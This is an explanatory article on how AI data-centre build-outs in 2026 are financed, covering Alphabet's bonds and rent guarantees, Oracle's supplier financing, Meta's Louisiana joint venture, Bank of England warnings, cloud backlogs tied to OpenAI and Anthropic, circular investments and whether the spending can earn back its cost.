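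The new ordinary shares were about 0.7% of those outstanding, so existing owners' stakes shrank very little. They have lost more from the fall in the share price. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元* that Alphabet's shares fell as much as 13.7% the day after its October results, to a low of $280.36. At that price, investors who bought in June had lost about a fifth of their money.

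### How much are the companies borrowing?

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That would be about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, according to *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026), a Dow Jones report on the central bank's findings. Including chipmakers and data centre operators, the industry will borrow more this year than the British government.

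Alphabet had issued about $80 billion of bonds by the end of September. If the Bank counted all of them as AI-related, Alphabet accounts for roughly a quarter of the total.

Alphabet has borrowed for long periods in several currencies. One sterling bond doesn't mature until 2126, and as of June, only $2.0 billion of its bonds were due within a year. A sudden rise in interest rates would therefore make new borrowing more expensive, but Alphabet wouldn't have to refinance much of its old debt at the higher rates.

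Alphabet's interest costs are also small relative to its profits. Between April and June, they came to about $1.6 billion, including interest added to the value of unfinished assets. That was 4% of its $40.8 billion operating profit. Its long-term debt has since risen from $98.2 billion to $125.1 billion.

Investors can insure Alphabet's bonds against default with contracts called credit default swaps. After the October results, the price of five years' cover rose by as much as 0.053 percentage points, to 0.84% of the insured debt a year, or $84,000 for every $10 million. If a default would cost bondholders 60% of their money, that price implies a yearly default risk of about 1.4%. The true risk is probably lower, because the price also includes the seller's profit.

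Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) that bondholders worry sooner than shareholders because they share in the losses if AI fails badly but get only their interest if it pays off. Shareholders could make enormous gains if it pays off.

### How does Oracle plan to get back to positive cash flow?

Oracle told investors in late October 2026 that it expects free cash flow to be positive again by 2028. IT之家 reports that Oracle plans to use supplier financing and customer prepayments to reduce what it must pay upfront for each project.

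With supplier financing, Oracle would get equipment now and pay for some of it later. With prepayments, a customer would pay for computing power before using it. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of servers and rents them to one customer for five years, earning $3 billion a year after running costs. In the second row below, the supplier waits a year for half its money, and the customer pays $2 billion of the final year's bill in advance.

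| Cash flow, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for everything at once | −7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Supplier waits and customer prepays | 0 | −2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The project makes the same $5 billion either way, before any interest the supplier charges. But the company no longer has to find $7 billion in the first year. The supplier now risks $5 billion if the company fails, and the customer could lose its $2 billion if the company never delivers.

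Such arrangements can also make free cash flow look healthier than it is. US accounting rules generally treat a long-delayed payment to a supplier as the repayment of a debt, so it never appears in capex. In the example, the company would report free cash flow of $3 billion in the second year even though its cash fell by $2 billion. If Oracle meets its 2028 target, investors will still need to check how much it owes its suppliers.

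Oracle has less room for mistakes than Alphabet, because its leases may outlast the customer contracts that are meant to pay for them.

### How does a developer borrow against a lease?

A developer can borrow billions of dollars against a signed lease and start building before the tenant pays any rent, according to the Morgan Stanley analysis that Axios summarised.

Take the earlier example of a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, and suppose the building costs $8 billion.

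1. The technology company signs the lease.
2. The developer shows the lease to lenders. After $100 million a year of upkeep, it expects to have $900 million a year left.
3. The lenders want that income to be 1.25 times the yearly loan payments, as a safety margin, so the payments can be up to $720 million.
4. At 6% interest over 15 years, payments of $720 million support a loan of about $7.0 billion. The developer puts in the other $1.0 billion.
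5. The developer builds the data centre and hands it over. The tenant starts paying rent, which the developer uses to repay the loan.

The size of the loan depends heavily on the tenant. If a young AI company had signed the same lease, lenders might charge 9% and require income of 1.6 times the loan payments. They would then lend only about $4.5 billion, and the developer would have to find $3.5 billion itself.

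During construction, the developer and its lenders carry most of the risk, since a tenant may be able to leave if the building is late. After the handover, the main risk is that the tenant can't or won't pay.

If developers borrowed against all $1.3 trillion of the five companies' future leases on the terms in the example, they would borrow about $600 billion. This estimate is rough because building costs and lease lengths vary. Adding the $600 billion to the leases would double-count part of what AI will cost, because developers repay the loans from the rent.

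### What did Meta promise in Louisiana?

Meta used a version of this arrangement for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture, owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta. The partners expected the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections to cost about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, while Meta contributed land and unfinished construction and received about $3 billion back.

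Investors led by the bond manager PIMCO lent the project about $27 billion through bonds that mature in 2049 and pay roughly 6.6% interest. If the venture repaid the bonds in equal yearly payments from 2029, each payment would be about $2.5 billion. Meta's rent of $3.1 billion a year would exceed that by about a quarter, but the venture would still owe the bondholders about $24 billion when Meta's first lease ends after four years.

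Few investors would lend for 20 years based on a four-year lease, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference, up to a cap.

Suppose Meta left after four years, when the guaranteed amount was $24 billion and the site was worth $15 billion. Meta would pay the $9 billion difference, up to the cap, on top of the rent it had already paid. Any loss beyond the cap would fall first on the venture's owners, including Meta, and then on the bondholders.

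The arrangement spares Meta from paying for construction up front and keeps the bonds off its balance sheet, but Meta still carries much of the risk that it will stop wanting the building. The Bloomberg tally leaves out the guarantee, so it understates what leaving Hyperion might cost Meta.

### Why does Alphabet guarantee other companies' rent?

Alphabet's backstops let smaller companies rent data centres on terms that lenders would normally offer only for a much stronger tenant. Alphabet provides them mainly to sell its AI chips, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026).

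*谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, describes a typical deal. A developer, often a former cryptocurrency miner such as TeraWulf or Hut 8, builds the data centre. Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, rents and runs it. The building houses Google's Tensor Processing Units, and Fluidstack sells the computing power to Anthropic. Alphabet promises the developer that it will cover the rent if Fluidstack can't.

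People familiar with the decisions told The Information that Alphabet expects to earn much more from chip sales than the guarantees oblige it to pay. Comparing chip revenue with the guaranteed rent would make the deals look better than they are, because the chips also cost money to make. By the summer, Alphabet had backed about ten projects, all still unfinished, with a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts.

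The headline totals for June and September exaggerate how fast these promises grew. June's $51.4 billion covers only signed backstops and guarantees, but September's $98.5 billion also includes promises whose terms were not final. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) gives the breakdown for September.

| Alphabet, maximum payout, $ billion | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
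|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data centre backstops | 16.9 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Guarantees for power equipment | 5.7 | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Signed total | 22.6 | 51.4 | 70.8 |
| Further backstops, not yet final | no figure | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Total including further backstops | no figure | 75.5 | 98.5 |

On the same basis, the total rose by $23 billion, or 30%, in three months, rather than nearly doubling as the figures given earlier suggested. Power equipment accounted for two-thirds of the increase. Signed data centre backstops grew by only $4.2 billion, after rising by $26.9 billion in the first half of the year.

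信報 reports that Alphabet may also have to buy back AI chip systems from customers in some circumstances. Sean's three items add up to $98.5 billion, which may or may not include any buybacks.

About $10 billion of the backstops that are not yet final are for Crux AI, a computing venture between Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet owns a minority stake in Crux, plans to guarantee its data centre costs and, according to Rijo, counts a $16.8 billion contract with it among future sales. If Crux failed, Alphabet could lose an investment and a customer just as it had to start paying on the guarantee.

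### Who loses if a tenant stops paying?

Who bears the loss if a tenant defaults depends on whether someone has guaranteed the rent. Suppose the young AI company in the earlier example defaults after five years, with $10 billion of rent still to pay, and a new tenant takes the building at 70% of the old rent. The table compares the outcome with and without an Alphabet backstop, assuming the backstop lets the developer get the larger, cheaper loan.

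| $ billion | No backstop | Alphabet backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Original loan | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Developer's own money | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| New tenant's rent, per year | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Alphabet's payment, per year | 0 | 0.30 |
| Upkeep, per year | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loan payment, per year | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Left for the developer, per year | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Without a backstop, the developer takes the whole loss. Its yearly income after loan payments falls from about $340 million to about $40 million, but the lenders still get their money. If the new tenant paid only 50% of the old rent, the developer could not cover the loan payments, and the lenders would start to lose money too.

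With the backstop, the developer and its lenders lose nothing, and Alphabet pays $3 billion over ten years. The developer also has much less of its own money at stake from the start, so it has less reason to choose its tenant carefully.

Alphabet also receives warrants (rights to buy shares) from some developers to offset possible losses. The warrants would probably be worth least when tenants were defaulting.

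The chips inside the building are financed separately. Broadcom, which helps design them, has given its own guarantees in many of these deals, according to 张. If a single AI developer defaults, Fluidstack could lose its income, Alphabet could have to pay the rent, and Broadcom or the chips' lenders could lose the value of the machines.

Alphabet's accounts suggest that it expects to pay very little. In June it recorded a liability of $815 million for backstops with a maximum payout of $43.8 billion. The liability was 1.9% of the maximum, about what a 10% chance of default with a 20% loss after reletting would give. In December it was 0.4%. Alphabet recorded only $77 million of losses on these contracts in the first half of 2026, so most of the rise probably came from how it valued the newer deals when it signed them.

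An average like this is a poor guide to an AI slump, when several tenants could default at once. Many of the projects may also depend on the same final customer. Alphabet could still manage the bill. If every tenant covered by the $48.0 billion of signed backstops defaulted, the buildings stayed empty and the payments were spread over ten years, Alphabet would pay $4.8 billion a year, less than 3% of the cash its operations now bring in.

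### Why is the Bank of England worried?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, focuses mainly on how the financing connects different parts of the financial system. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting global growth but calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another.

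Arrangements like Meta's and Alphabet's cause some of this opacity. Developers often borrow through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold a single project, and a technology company supports the borrowing with a lease or guarantee. Lenders to one project may not know how many similar promises that technology company has made elsewhere.

The Bank of England puts the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at just over $4 trillion. The total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as existing debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the companies as the five in the Bloomberg tally plus SpaceX. Adding the recorded obligations of about $770 billion for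 Morgan Stanley's slightly different group of companies to Bloomberg's $3.2 trillion gives a similar total of almost $4 trillion. Neither the Bank's figure nor Bloomberg's is an estimate of losses.

Stress could spread through share prices as well as loans. If investors became less optimistic about AI, funds that had bought technology shares with borrowed money might have to sell other assets to repay it. The Bank warns that these sales could extend to government bonds. In the week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Morningstar. Prices later partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the swings larger by cutting their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was limited.

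Heavy borrowing can also affect people with no stake in AI. The Bank thinks the demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would raise borrowing costs for governments, households and other businesses. It expects AI companies to need more finance in 2027, including from private credit funds, which lend to companies without going through banks or the public bond market.

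### Can the companies bear the load?

Alphabet could very probably pay for its commitments even if its cash from operations fell. In June it had $242.5 billion in cash and tradable securities, and $101.1 billion of debt. If its cash from operations fell by a fifth, to about $144 billion a year, it would be about $70 billion short of the $213.4 billion it needs for purchases due in the 12 months after September. Dividends and taxes on employees' shares would add roughly $35 billion to the shortfall. At that rate, the cash and securities it held in June would last more than two years without new borrowing, and longer if it stopped paying dividends.

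Those savings could shrink in the same slump that reduces Alphabet's income. The value of Alphabet's tradable securities rose by $90 billion in the first half of 2026, but the company bought only about $10 billion more than it sold. Most of the rest must have come from higher prices and from private stakes that became tradable. In the third quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, which Lango attributed to SpaceX.

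The Bank of England also reports that Britain's financial system has been resilient so far. That suggests it can withstand moderate falls in share prices, but no fall has yet coincided with defaults on large data centre loans, most of which are too new to have gone through a downturn.

The financing is weaker outside Alphabet. Oracle has to fund its expansion while its free cash flow stays negative for at least another year. Young AI companies and the neoclouds that serve them have smaller savings, and developers may owe most of a building's cost before they receive any rent. If Alphabet or Meta has guaranteed the payments, its shareholders will absorb much of any losses. If nobody has guaranteed them, the developer's investors will lose money first, followed by its lenders.

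## Who is expected to buy the computing capacity?

Customers have signed contracts for roughly $2.4 trillion of future services from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for about 40% of that. Meta has no comparable contracts, because it plans to use most of its capacity itself and to earn the money back mainly through advertising.

### Do the order books match the commitments?

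A revenue backlog is the value of contracted sales that the seller has not yet delivered. In the table below, Alphabet's figure comes from Rijo, Amazon's from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and Oracle's from *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (Moadel, 2026). Microsoft's figure is its reported commercial backlog at the end of 2025, which also includes office software.

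| $ billion | Revenue backlog | Date of backlog | Commitments in the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 567.7 | September 2026 | 1,054.9 |
| Amazon (cloud business only) | about 578 | September 2026 | 419.3 for the whole company |
| Oracle | 664 | August 2026 | about 900, together with Microsoft |
| Microsoft | 625 | December 2025 | See Oracle |
| Meta | no comparable figure | | 824.9 |

A cloud company's backlog of signed customer contracts need not match its spending commitments. If the company signs a $10 billion contract and serves it with machines it already owns, its backlog grows by $10 billion but its commitments don't change. If it then orders $6 billion of servers for its own search engine, only its commitments rise. Customers who pay by the hour also bring in revenue, but they can leave at any time, so the backlog excludes them.

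Even so, Alphabet is relying much more than before on its own products and on customers who have not signed yet. Its cloud backlog was $155 billion in September 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), more than its $136.3 billion of commitments. Over the next year the backlog multiplied by 3.7 and the commitments by 7.7, so the backlog now equals only 54% of them. Alphabet's own needs are large, with a billion users on the Gemini app alone, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

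Alphabet's backlog has also grown more slowly since the spring. It rose by more than $200 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic signed its big contract with Google, and by about $54 billion in each of the next two quarters. AllMind's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (2026) puts the backlog at $514 billion in June. If Alphabet signed its $16.8 billion contract with its joint venture Crux AI in the third quarter, that contract made up almost a third of the quarter's increase.

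### Why Meta has no order book

Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's $201 billion revenue in 2025. Its data centres mainly serve its own products, so they would bring in more revenue if users stayed longer, advertisers paid more for better-targeted ads, or people paid for its AI products. None of that extra revenue is under contract. Meta's commitments equal about four years of its 2025 revenue. It also plans to rent out spare computing power, but the plan is too new to have produced a backlog like its rivals'.

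But Meta is also a large buyer of other companies' capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a November count of signed contracts for AI computing, ranks Microsoft third among buyers with $70.9 billion and Meta fourth with $65.2 billion. Some of the demand for data centres therefore comes from companies that are building their own.

### How much of the backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic?

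In the spring of 2026, IEEE ComSoc attributed over $1 trillion of an estimated $2 trillion in expected purchases of computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic, listing the Financial Times among its sources. Anthropic has since published its contract terms because it filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has not filed, so information about its contracts comes mainly from its suppliers and from announcements.

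| Contract | Size | Length | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with Oracle | $300 billion | Five years | No cancellation terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI with Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public | No cancellation terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI with Amazon | About $138 billion | Eight years for the largest part | No cancellation terms in the announcement |
| Anthropic with Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
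| Anthropic with Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Anthropic with Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Anthropic with SpaceX | Up to $45 billion | About three years | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

The OpenAI–Amazon figure is AIStockWire's $248 billion for Amazon minus Anthropic's minimum. The terms with the three cloud companies come from Sean. SpaceX rents AI supercomputers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The investment site inter.capital describes the exit clause.

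Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon work much like a take-or-pay clause. Anthropic can end any of its three cloud contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The suppliers must also deliver the capacity before they can record the revenue.

Setting these contracts against the backlogs gives a rough update of the two developers' share.

| $ billion | Backlog | OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
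|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 664 | 300 | 45% |
| Microsoft | 625 | 295 | 47% |
| Amazon | 578 | 248 | 43% |
| Alphabet | 568 | at least 121 | at least 21% |
| Total | 2,435 | at least 964 | about 40% |

The two developers' 40% share could be too high, because it counts contracts at their original value even though suppliers have already delivered part of some of them. It could also be too low. Anthropic expects to pay Google another $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but left this out of its table of obligations. If Alphabet includes that money in its backlog, Anthropic accounts for 43% to 48% of Alphabet's backlog, and the two developers account for about 45% of the four companies' total. The drop from half to 40% may therefore be due to the method rather than a wider spread of customers.

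Oracle looks the most exposed, because OpenAI alone accounts for nearly half of its orders, on a contract far shorter than Oracle's leases.

### How circular financing works

Cloud companies also own shares in the developers that buy from them, so some of the money that comes in as sales may have started out as their own investment. Alphabet held 14% of Anthropic before it promised in April 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more, according to IEEE ComSoc. Google can make $30 billion of further funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports. That would leave $10 billion without such a condition. Here is how $10 billion could travel, with invented costs:

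1. Alphabet pays Anthropic $10 billion for new shares. The shares are an asset, so Alphabet's profit does not change.
2. Anthropic spends the $10 billion on Google's cloud, and Alphabet records $10 billion of revenue.
3. Providing the computing costs Google $6 billion, so Alphabet reports an operating profit of $4 billion.
4. Other investors buy Anthropic shares at a price 50% higher. Alphabet records a further $5 billion gain on its stake.

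Alphabet has reported $10 billion of sales and $9 billion of profit before tax, although nobody outside the circle has paid for any computing. Its cash has fallen by $6 billion, and in return it owns shares worth $15 billion on paper. The shares will keep that value only if Anthropic can sell its own products at a profit.

Alphabet recorded $99 billion of gains on its shareholdings between April and June 2026, mostly on Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Fortune (2026). After tax, these gains came to $77.1 billion, or 69% of the quarter's net income. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter, more than half of its pre-tax profit.

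IEEE ComSoc calls the arrangement a "merry-go-round" and argues that the cloud companies' investments allowed the developers to sign such large contracts. On this view, the backlog overstates how much computing anyone would buy with their own money. As with Crux, a slump could also make a cloud company lose both an investment and a customer.

Since November 2025, Alphabet has promised to invest $40 billion in Anthropic, Amazon up to $25 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, for a total of up to $70 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the Amazon and Microsoft figures. Anthropic has promised the three companies at least $276.2 billion. Even if it received the full $70 billion and spent it all on their clouds, that would cover only about a quarter of its minimum commitment.

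Google and Microsoft then bought more shares in November 2026, alongside five chip companies. Anthropic (2026) put the whole sale at $26.0 billion. Attributing that full amount to the two cloud companies would raise the proportion to 35%, which is too high because the chip companies bought some of the shares.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to its cloud contract with Amazon. The investment could cover a little over a third of what OpenAI has now promised to pay Amazon.

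Circular money is therefore large enough to have brought some contracts forward or made them bigger, but too small to pay for most of them. The rest of the money has to come from the developers' customers or from investors who don't sell computing.

### Are end customers paying more?

Anthropic's customers are paying far more than they did a year ago. The figures below come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and from Sean. Some were calculated by subtraction.

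| Anthropic, $ billion | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure cost | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | no figure | no figure |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | no figure | −1.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 |

In the latest quarter, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from customers and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because a company dependent on its suppliers' money could not cover its computing bill from sales. Anthropic's operating loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. The company also used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long contracts.

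Anthropic's revenue comes from a fairly broad group of customers. More than 11,900 had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total.

One reason for caution is that revenue growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Another is that some of the buyers are probably young software companies that themselves depend on investors' money. Anthropic also counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys its models through a cloud company, even though the cloud company keeps a share.

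OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends $1 on OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI records only its own cut of about 20 cents, while Anthropic would record the whole dollar. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, well below the roughly $70 billion that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to make it comparable with Anthropic's. On the day of the Financial Times report, Oracle's shares fell 6% and those of CoreWeave, a neocloud, fell 8%.

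Sales at the cloud companies are a second test. Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% in the first quarter of 2026, 82% in the second and 103% in the third, when it reached $30.7 billion. Its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Its larger rivals grew more slowly. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 37% in the second quarter, and Microsoft's Azure grew about 40% early in the year.

Anthropic's direct spending explains at most about 39% of the growth in Google Cloud's quarterly revenue, which rose by about $15.6 billion in a year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and SpaceX's monthly fee would account for $3.75 billion of that. The 39% figure assumes that Google received all of the remaining $6.15 billion, but Amazon certainly received some of it. Some of Google Cloud's other growth could still depend on Anthropic, because Google also sells chip systems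 to companies that rent computing to Anthropic.

### Can OpenAI and Anthropic pay what they have promised?

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, more than Meta. It owes less than a third of that to the three cloud companies, and chips and data centre leases probably make up most of the rest. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is for deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, which would include those for the extra capacity from Google.

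| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at the latest pace | $68 billion | almost $50 billion |
| Yearly payments for computing | $69.8 billion due by September 2027 | About $77 billion to Oracle and Amazon, plus Microsoft |
| Latest large fundraising | $117.6 billion, November 2026 | $122 billion, March 2026 |

OpenAI would pay about $108 billion a year, more than twice its revenue, if its payments were spread evenly over each contract. This estimate spreads $300 billion over five years and $138 billion over eight, and assumes that its Microsoft contract also runs for eight years. OpenAI will pay less than that in the first years, because suppliers are still building much of the capacity, and more in the later years.

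Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments in September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. It then raised $91.6 billion in its stock market listing and $26.0 billion from the private share sale. In total, it has about $264 billion to draw on, before fees. The listing price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

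If Anthropic stopped growing, its $264 billion would last until roughly the end of 2030. This assumes that its revenue stays at $68 billion a year and its costs other than computing at about $23 billion, leaving $45 billion a year for computing. It would be $25 billion short in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects nearly half of its $895.4 billion in commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, which implies payments of about $114 billion a year from October 2027 and a yearly gap of about $69 billion. If it also bought the extra capacity from Google, the money would run out in early 2030.

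So Anthropic can afford a pause in its growth but not a long fall in revenue, and it would still have about $455 billion of commitments to pay after 2030. To pay the $114 billion a year from sales and cover its other costs, it would need about twice its current revenue. Its quarterly revenue grew by more than $5 billion in the three months to September, so its revenue looks likely to double within a couple of years unless growth slows sharply.

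OpenAI depends much more on investors. If it owed $108 billion a year and had revenue of $50 billion, it would be $58 billion short before paying for staff or anything else. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover that gap for about two years. By then it would need to have more than doubled its revenue, raised more money, or persuaded its suppliers to accept less.

If OpenAI took less capacity, the cloud companies could rent it to someone else. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing in a single quarter, which suggests that they would find a buyer at current demand. But most other customers are far smaller. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI and Anthropic hold 89% of all signed contracts for AI computing, so if either cut back sharply, the other would be the only existing customer large enough to take over most of that capacity.

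## Can the spending earn its cost back?

Much of the spending can probably earn its cost back if chips keep earning good money for about six years and demand keeps growing as fast as it has in 2026. Cloud profits at Amazon and Google are now rising quickly enough to give a reasonable return on new data centres. If servers were worth running for only three years, Amazon's profit growth would be too slow for that.

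### What must $1 trillion of infrastructure earn?

As an illustration, suppose a company spends $1 trillion on data centres. It puts 60% into servers that last six years and 40% into buildings that last 25, and it wants a 10% yearly return. If each asset earns the same amount every year of its life, rearranging the earlier present-value formula gives:

Yearly income needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ)

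Here r is the return and n is the asset's life in years. The servers must earn about $138 billion a year and the buildings $44 billion, for a total of $182 billion before the costs of power and staff.

| Life of the servers | Servers, per year | Buildings, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $138 billion | $44 billion | $182 billion |
| Five years | $158 billion | $44 billion | $202 billion |
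| Three years | $241 billion | $44 billion | $285 billion |

Running costs add little. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At those prices, $1 trillion would buy about 26 gigawatts, which would cost $24 billion a year to run, bringing the total to about $205 billion.

A separate cost model from Epoch AI gives a slightly higher estimate. It puts the full yearly cost of one gigawatt, including a return on the investment, at $8.5 billion, or about $224 billion for $1 trillion of infrastructure. If the computers last only three years, the cost rises to about $13 billion per gigawatt, or $342 billion.

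The six-year life matches or comes close to what the companies use in their accounts. According to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), they once assumed servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six. Meta uses five and a half years for most of its servers. But in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet lists the useful lives of its property and equipment among its estimates and warns that actual results could differ materially.

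The 60/40 split slightly understates the share spent on short-lived equipment. It follows Alphabet's spending plan for 2026, in which the 40% includes networking equipment that wears out about as fast as servers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of every $44 billion spent, or 68%. With that split, the $182 billion becomes $191 billion.

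### How does that compare with what AI earns now?

OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year at their latest pace, but only part of that reaches the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. If other developers spent the same share, their customers would have to pay about $350 billion a year to support $1 trillion of infrastructure. That is about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic take in today.

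Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will have spent roughly $1.5 trillion on long-lived assets between 2023 and the end of 2026. On the same assumption, the two developers' current revenue would support only about $335 billion of that spending.

The difference doesn't measure losses, because some of the $1.5 trillion went on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and much of the newest equipment is not yet in use. The companies also earn money from AI that never passes through a developer, for example when Meta shows better-chosen adverts or a bank runs its own model on Amazon's machines. But sales of AI models would have to grow several-fold to pay for the build-out on their own.

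### Why Amazon expects it to pay

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the current spending to the first years of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Amazon invested for years before demand caught up, and AWS now supplies most of the company's operating profit. The Next Web points out that the original build-out cost a fraction of what the industry now commits in a single year, so a mistake would cost far more this time.

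AWS's results support Jassy so far. Its sales rose 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which Amazon (2026) called its fastest growth in nearly five years. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion a year earlier to $17.8 billion, on sales of $46.0 billion.

*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy expects AWS sales to grow by about 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to pass $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. AWS sales are now running at $184 billion a year. To reach $1 trillion in five years, they would have to grow by about 40% every year. To reach it in ten, growth could slow to about 14% a year after the first two years. Ten years is far more plausible, but by then Amazon will have retired many of the servers it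 is buying today.

A better test of today's spending is how much extra profit it has brought. The illustrative company would record $116 billion of depreciation a year, $100 billion on the servers and $16 billion on the buildings. Subtracting that from the $182 billion leaves $66 billion of operating profit. To return 10%, new spending must therefore add yearly operating profit equal to about 7% of its cost.

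| | Rise in yearly cloud operating profit | Capex, 12 months to September 2026 | Rise in profit as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $26 billion | $211 billion | 12% |
| Alphabet | about $30 billion | $160 billion | about 19% |

The rise in profit is the difference between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, multiplied by four. Amazon and Google are both well above the 7% mark, even though their capex also pays for other things, such as Amazon's robots and satellites and Google's search engine. If new equipment takes a year to produce profit, Amazon's result is even better, because the rise equals 22% of its capex in the previous 12 months.

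The test cannot separate AI from the rest of the cloud business, and some of the extra profit came from equipment bought earlier. It also doesn't show whether customers will keep paying as much in 2030. Amazon's shares still fell 7% after it published these results. They also showed that the company had spent $42.4 billion more over 12 months than its operations brought in.

The other half of the companies' case is that better models can do work that customers could not previously hand to a machine. Use of Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, rose nearly 17-fold in a year, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The largest US companies spent almost seven times as much on Bedrock, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors.

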